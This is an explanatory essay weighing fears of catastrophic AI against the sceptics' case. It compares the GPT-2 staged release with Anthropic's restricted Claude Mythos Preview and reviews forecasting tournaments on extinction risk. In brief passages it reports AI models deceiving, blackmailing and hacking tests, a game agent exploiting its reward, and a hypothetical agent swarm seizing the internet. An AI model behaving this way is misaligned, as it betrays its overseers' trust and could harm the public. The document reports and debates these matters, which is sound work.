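# Whether to fear dangerous AI systems, and how to prepare without paranoia

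## The two positions and the terms they use

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some officials and academics, believe advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, by which they mean mass death, the breakdown of essential services or, at the extreme, human extinction. They want society to prepare now. Their critics think this fear is exaggerated, serves the industry's interests, or distracts from the damage AI already does. The argument dates back at least to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but for most of that time few people outside the field followed it.

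In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague, publicly backed him and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. A worried reader new to the field will want to know whether the danger is real and what anyone should do about it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raises the second question in practical terms by asking whether there is still any point in paying into a pension.

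A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, where programmers type instructions to a computer. Agents are already in routine use at work. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes programmers who have largely stopped writing code and instead supervise agents, which can create further agents to help them. Superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is still hypothetical.

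People fear three things from these systems. One is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in growing a pathogen. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference the chatbot makes compared with the internet and other available help.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a well-known small example from his time at OpenAI. In 2016, researchers there trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for its score. The program steered the boat to the middle of the course, ran over a high-score barrel, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came back to hit the barrel again. It repeated this indefinitely and never finished the race.

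Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in September 2026, when he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) quotes the warning as an example of irresponsible talk.

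### The case for concern

Clark's speech, from October 2025, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from 2026, are useful statements of the concerned side because both men also expect great benefits from AI. Both also help to run a company that sells it, a point to which the sceptics return. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are rising fast.
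2. Developers cannot fully predict how a new model will behave.
3. Some of the harms that such models could cause, or help people to cause, cannot be undone.
4. Preparation takes years.
5. So society should begin to prepare before it has proof that the harm is coming.

The argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the chance of it is too large to ignore and the danger could arrive faster than the defences against it.

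Amodei supports the first premise with recent progress. Three years before he wrote, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely produce a line of code; by 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their programming to AI. He and his co-founders had earlier helped document "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and training. If the trend holds, he expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything within a few years, though he grants that it may not. Clark adds that the leading laboratories spent tens of billions of dollars on this expectation in 2025. That spending is stronger evidence that they believe it than that it is true.

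The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. Clark compares the process to growing something, because engineers set up the conditions and what emerges is more complex than anything they could have designed. Amodei lists unwanted behaviour that researchers have observed, including deception, blackmail and cheating on tests by hacking the software they run in.

Amodei thinks that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will persist, and that some of the persistent ones will be destructive. The damage they do will grow as models become more capable. He does not claim that models must turn on humanity. The argument for that stronger view is that power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on enough different tasks will learn to seek power as a general habit, and will eventually seek it at our expense. Amodei thinks this is loose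 reasoning about incentives, not a proof. It assumes a machine that pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas his company's researchers find that models have a jumble of humanlike motives absorbed from their training text.

The third premise is hard to dispute if it means only that deaths cannot be undone. People disagree about whether AI enables anyone to cause harm on that scale, and they cannot settle this by general argument. On the fourth premise, Clark expects some kind of crisis and wants the means of dealing with it to exist beforehand, because a frightened public will accept far more drastic measures than a calm one.

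The two men ask for milder measures than their language might suggest. Clark wants the public to force companies to publish what they know about the things people worry about, including jobs, child safety and models that misbehave. Amodei wants companies to act voluntarily, alongside narrow laws. He concedes that regulation often backfires and that the sceptics it would bind might be right. He wrote that heavier measures should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He also tells his own side to avoid "doomerism", by which he means treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way.

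### The case against alarm

Sceptics tend to conflate four claims: that the harm is impossible, that it is distant, that the people warning of it are self-interested, and that the warning itself does damage. These need separating because evidence for one may not support another.

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* rejects the danger most flatly, arguing that AI has no mind and so cannot decide to wipe anyone out. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in technology, had made much the same case in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that expecting it to want to kill us is a category error. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave a more careful version in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that humans combine intelligence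 with a drive to dominate, but that a designed intelligence need not have that drive. He also mocked the idea of a machine that wrecks the world while single-mindedly pursuing a goal we gave it, because it assumes engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it.

The boat is a partial answer, because it had no mind or urge to dominate and still did something its makers had not wanted. Clark says his fear does not depend on whether AI systems are self-aware. If Amodei is right that models behave differently in different circumstances, testing helps less than Pinker assumes, because a fault could stay hidden until after release. Even if the claim of impossibility is sound, it rules out only machines that turn on us. TechCentral.ie grants that people might use AI to design terrible weapons, but insists that the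 problem in that case is the people. Such misuse is one of the things the other side wants to prepare for.

Pinker also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, replied in late September 2026 with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He returns to a 2022 debate about models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Pinker doubted that larger models would get past such failures, but the next generation did. Alexander also cites research in which a single general factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on a given test. This evidence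 is a strong reply to anyone who expected progress to stop, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, because the need to run them might slow down even a very clever machine.

Claims that the danger is distant can be tested as the predicted dates arrive. In April 2025 Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, written in November 2026, Pinker (2026) remarks that 2027 was then about six weeks away. The remark is fair to the title but a little unfair to the forecast, since the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. A more serious version of the claim concerns priorities. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the quarrel that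 followed revealed a budding conflict of identities between people most worried about the present effects of AI and people most worried about its future. Lost jobs and concentrated wealth are no less urgent because something worse may come later, but a danger twenty years away still deserves attention now if the defences take fifteen years to build.

Philip Ball, a science writer, makes the most interesting version of the charge of self-interest. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, he calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He objects to the framing and considers the probabilities irrelevant. After Silicon Valley had spent years cultivating the image of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't understand, he says, journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Calling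 the product dangerous is then another way of calling it powerful. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, is blunter about motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2025), he accuses companies of using safety fears to burden their competitors with regulation, and some entrepreneurs of using them to excite investors.

The other side has motives too. Clark complains of people who spend enormous sums to persuade the public that AI is just another tool, and Andreessen's fortune depends on technology companies doing well. Some who warn of the danger have given up jobs. Coxon left his, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Ball could still be right even if they are sincere, because he suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. But a claim's suspicious origin is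 a reason to check it and can't show that it is false.

Warnings also do damage. Pinker's 2018 essay is the fullest source on this, though his best examples are not about AI. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist helped set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion. He adds that people can worry about only so many things at once, so exotic dangers crowd out familiar ones, and that people who expect doom may stop trying to prevent it. His evidence for this last point is thin. He cites a 2013 survey in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should look after themselves and their loved ones, but the survey does not show whether warnings had made them think so.

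Others see more immediate harms. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argues that the real danger is an ordinary matter of computer security, and that the laboratories' preoccupation with a coming "machine god" makes it worse. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and some critics blamed people who warn about dangerous AI. The attacker had joined the online forum of Pause AI, a campaign group, and posted about thirty messages there. Shapira, himself a member of the group, says in *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs* that other members had clearly told the attacker that the group did not engage in violence.

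All of this could be true and the danger could still be real, and the two camps disagree less than their insults suggest. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his view that most scenarios of doom are "preposterous". But according to a summary of the letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), he also takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unchecked AI agents seriously, admits that he underestimated language models, and calls for careful safety engineering with independent oversight. The narrator of Robbins's satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), complains that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated.

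### Fear, false alarms and missed threats

Part of the confusion comes from the word "fear", which can mean an emotion, a belief about how probable something is, or a reason to act. Clark feels the emotion and describes himself as "deeply afraid", but he remains an optimist. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* compares the public to a smoker who knows the harm cigarettes do but keeps smoking, which is belief without action. People can also act without much fear, as most do when they insure a house they do not expect to burn down.

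People in AI use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Robbins approvingly quotes Pinker's description of these numbers as "moods with decimal points". Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher whom The Irish Times consulted, says that they vary so widely because nobody has a clue. But even someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of just over 10 per cent should not cash in a pension on that basis alone. The figure leaves a chance of nearly 90 per cent that AI will not have killed everyone within the decade, in which case the saver will still need an income. Whether a probability justifies a precaution depends on the precaution's drawbacks and whether it would work.

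Precautions can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning, or a burdensome precaution, against a harm that would not have happened. A missed threat is a harm that happens after people dismissed the warnings or never gave any. Reducing both requires better evidence, because with the same evidence, anyone who tries harder to avoid one will get more of the other. For example, a smoke detector sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off for burnt toast.

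It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a precaution was needed. In the 1990s computer scientists warned that old programs, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing happened. Either the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. Pinker likens the programmers who took the credit to a salesman of elephant repellent who cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. His evidence is that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either. Comparing those who prepared with those who did not is the right approach, but this comparison is imperfect. The unprepared may have had fewer old systems, and some of them were presumably running software that somebody else had already fixed.

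The same difficulty affects the long list of technological disasters that never came. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes nuclear war, overpopulation and the exhaustion of resources among them, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be assessed separately. The fear of nuclear war may have been exaggerated, it may have made governments careful enough to prevent one, or the world may have been lucky. A missed deadline is not a much better test. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* describes how commentators in 2023 brought up an old retweet by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, which they had read as giving humanity until that year to solve climate change, and announced that everyone was still here. Even if they had read it correctly, a deadline for solving a problem is not a predicted date for the end of the world.

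Extinction forecasts are the hardest to check. Forecasters normally define a prediction precisely, set a date and wait, but Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a satisfactory method when the prediction is that everybody dies. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses of money or life, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about larger ones.

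## Two models held back from release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

An AI company worried about its new model can decline to release it. This precaution needs no law or agreement with competitors, and the company can reverse it at any time. But it only delays the danger, because somebody else will build something similar, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. Anthropic did so in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei and Clark had a part in both decisions, since they helped write OpenAI's announcement before they helped found Anthropic.

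### GPT-2 and its staged release

A language model such as GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was more than ten times the size of its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, openly reported that the model repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

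That was good enough to worry OpenAI, which feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and fake posts, and send spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. People already did all of this by hand, but a machine might make it much cheaper. None of these harms is a catastrophe of the kind Amodei and Clark warn of today. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

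In May OpenAI settled on a plan it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and, between releases, study the risks and see what people did with the smaller ones. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the months and sizes. Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November.

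| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

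Four research institutions studied the models in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people whether news stories written by GPT-2 were credible. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. In a follow-up study, an automatic filter replaced the person, and people rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is sound but limited, because the scores show only that the full model was not much more convincing than the one already in circulation. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away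 because the story sounded plausible.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models could write propaganda for each cause. Misuse was therefore possible, but it was still unclear whether anyone was doing it or whether anyone would notice.

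OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but a detector that accurate can still raise many false alarms. If a website checked 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, with a program that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 by real people. OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably have to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

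To look for misuse, OpenAI watched public forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. In November it announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues noted that most of these people did not seem to understand the technology. They also thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring would miss governments and competent criminals, who do not plan their operations on public forums.

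Other people were also building GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication on 6 June and intended to publish it. A week later, after talking to other researchers, Leahy (2019) announced that he would not. His copy was weaker than the original, but he explained in an *Addendum* that it might still help somebody build a better one faster. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replication. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

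The public therefore had something close to the full model about six months after the announcement, and more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Anyone could download the Brown model during those months, and OpenAI still saw no serious misuse. This is a rough test, but the alarm about GPT-2 itself was probably false, or at least premature. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that a model of GPT-2's class by then cost around $20 to train and that much larger ones were freely available. He was introducing an essay in which Clark looked back on the decision and compared forecasting AI to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen and wrong about when.

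### Publicity or rehearsal

Many academic researchers had never believed GPT-2 was dangerous. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaint that the model was a bigger version of something OpenAI had already published and that the only reason to withhold it was to generate hype. The Next Web blamed how the news was presented, and thought a fair headline would have announced an improved text generator. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, a common practice, and many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day.

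Critics also argued that secrecy made people less safe. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that OpenAI had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed imitators, because large language models were the best available tools for spotting text that such models generate. Howard worried that a foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily find the $100,000 or so that he thought a replication might cost in practice, while the small organisations that might resist it could not. But he also saw value in a pause. Security researchers who discover a flaw in a program normally warn people before publishing the details, and he did not want AI developers to get used to doing otherwise. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

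The arguments in OpenAI's defense did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Clark, then the company's policy director, argued that if researchers ever built an AI with general abilities like ours, they would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* went further and defended the decision on its merits, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless developers consider misuse before they publish.

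Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released Grover, a similar model, in stages, although the institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned whether OpenAI had needed the fanfare. But four years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), experts still disagreed about staged release and had no standard timetable for it. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

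Withholding GPT-2 also had drawbacks. Researchers outside OpenAI's partnerships went without the full model for months, and the public may be slower to believe later warnings after one false alarm. Because OpenAI kept its training data private, the Brown students assembled a substitute and gave it away. People were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

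### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its warning was much more specific. All large programs contain mistakes. Some are vulnerabilities, which let outsiders do things the makers never intended, such as reading private data. An exploit takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch repairs it. A vulnerability unknown to the makers is called a "zero-day" because they have had no days to fix it. Anthropic stated on the launch page for its *Project Glasswing* that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. It attributed this to the model's general skill with software. If that is correct, other companies' models will acquire the same ability as they get better at programming, even if nobody intends it.

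Project Glasswing was Anthropic's alternative to a public release. It gave the model to organisations that defend important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised to share what it learned. It set aside up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Glasswing was a safety measure, but it also introduced a product to some of the world's largest software companies, at a listed price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

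On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners used the time to look for vulnerabilities in their software. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 10,000 that it classed as high or critical in severity ("serious" from here on). Cloudflare, a company that runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its browser, Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.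 At one bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. By June many partners were also using it to write patches and check new code before release.

### What outsiders could confirm

Most of these figures come from Anthropic or companies working with it, so Ball's complaint that calling a product dangerous is a way of calling it powerful has some force here. The best outside test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines frontier models. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next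 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May AISI published results for a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the first version AISI tested had not done. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's competing model, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

With only ten runs each, the gap between three successes and six could be luck. The two sets of results also don't show that Mythos Preview improved in a month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, and that some testers had worked with an earlier one.

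AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them and little of the protective software that real companies use. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, then tested the charge of hype. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. These estimates are quite uncertain, with a range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for the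 earlier Mythos version, or at benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The sceptics had a better case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Glasswing brought a great deal of money as well as a new model, and people who spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with any decent tool. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This suggests that the skill was less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement implied, though it does not prove that small models could have done the partners' work, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding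 an unknown one in a large program.

Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, was a harder test. Its code is among the most closely inspected in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thought the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws mattered. It also thought the advance on exploits was large and real.

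### How many flaws were repaired

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its progress report shows how far each later stage lagged behind the scanning.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
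| Checked flaws that proved to be real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that proved to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all of the checking. About nine in ten of the flaws they examined were real, though more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower figure for flaws of every severity. Of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to 281 projects, 97, or about 6 per cent, had confirmed patches.

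Anthropic offered three explanations. The industry usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days while the software's makers fix it, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. But maintainers were also overwhelmed, partly because other people had been sending them poor bug reports written by AI. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

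Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it did better. Mozilla fixed its 271 vulnerabilities, and business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using an ordinary public model. Open-source software had too few maintainers, many of them volunteers. Given that shortage, Anthropic's offer of $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations looks lopsided, even if maintainers can use some of the credits to write patches. In June the company announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

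### How long the head start lasted

The answer depends on which models count as comparable. GPT-5.5 had matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network by May, within about two months of the launch. On Epoch AI's broader index, GPT-5.5 had not caught up with the version the partners were using. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would have brought other models to its level in about November 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months of its June announcement, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

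Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, to the public sooner than that, in June 2026, about two months after Glasswing began. At the start of that month, it had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to make Mythos-level abilities generally available. It restricted Mythos 5, also released that month, to vetted partners because of its capabilities, so Fable 5 presumably gave the public less capability than the partners had. If Fable 5 is nevertheless comparable, the head start was shorter than the 90 days the industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw.

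The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models under export controls, the rules on what companies may supply abroad. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, and limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations too. Access to the most capable models therefore remained restricted after the original head start had ended.

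Some sceptics also pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the danger of releasing Mythos Preview, which was better at building exploits. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks, but it did not predict a sudden collapse.

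### The two decisions compared

OpenAI had little evidence in February 2019 that GPT-2 would do harm. Solaiman and colleagues concede that the company was unsure how to characterise the risk of disinformation. The Cornell surveys later showed that readers believed GPT-2's articles, but did not show that a shortage of believable articles had been holding propagandists back. Anthropic could point to flaws in software people used every day, and outside experts confirmed more than 1,500 of them. Such flaws are not enough to cause a catastrophe, since an attacker also has to get past any other defences a company has. But they were good evidence of a danger that would grow if nobody acted, and they gave Anthropic a much stronger reason for delay than OpenAI had.

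Independent checking was in one respect easier in 2019, because anyone with $50,000 could build a copy of GPT-2 and test it. In 2026 outsiders depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. That did not keep them quiet, since AISI reported the limits of its own tests and curl's maintainer was openly unimpressed. Still, testers who hope to see the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of this one. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should decide instead, partly so that testers don't fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

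The two decisions differ most in what people could do with the extra time. OpenAI's nine months produced some useful studies, an agreement for sharing models and a detector that was not accurate enough to use alone, but no software fix could stop readers from believing false stories. Mozilla's 271 repairs will protect Firefox users no matter how soon attackers get a model like Mythos Preview. As of 22 May, though, maintainers had yet to fix as many as 455 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, which left users of that software exposed.

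## Forecasters who tried to settle their disagreement about extinction

Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction by waiting, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, tried argument instead. In 2022 and again in 2023, it brought together people who disagreed about the danger and gave them time and some money to change each other's minds. Both times, their views barely changed.

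### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Williams, who worked on the results with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with proven records of short-term forecasting. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes teams competing for cash prizes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute wanted to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave anyone who knew something the others didn't a reason to share it persuasively.

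The results appear in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on its second attempt, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much larger for AI.

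Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions (out of 172) that had been settled and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four tests of AI progress, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

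This looks bad for the less worried group, but both groups also expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. More accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. A good short-term record therefore helps little in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

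### Two months of argument

Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for concern, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little. The institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of them. The two groups were therefore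 not meant to represent superforecasters or AI experts in general.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. They were forecasting whether an "existential catastrophe" would happen by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse so deep that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

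The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result very well, because each side could list the other's best arguments. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought that many things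 would have to go right for humanity to survive, and that nobody knew how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

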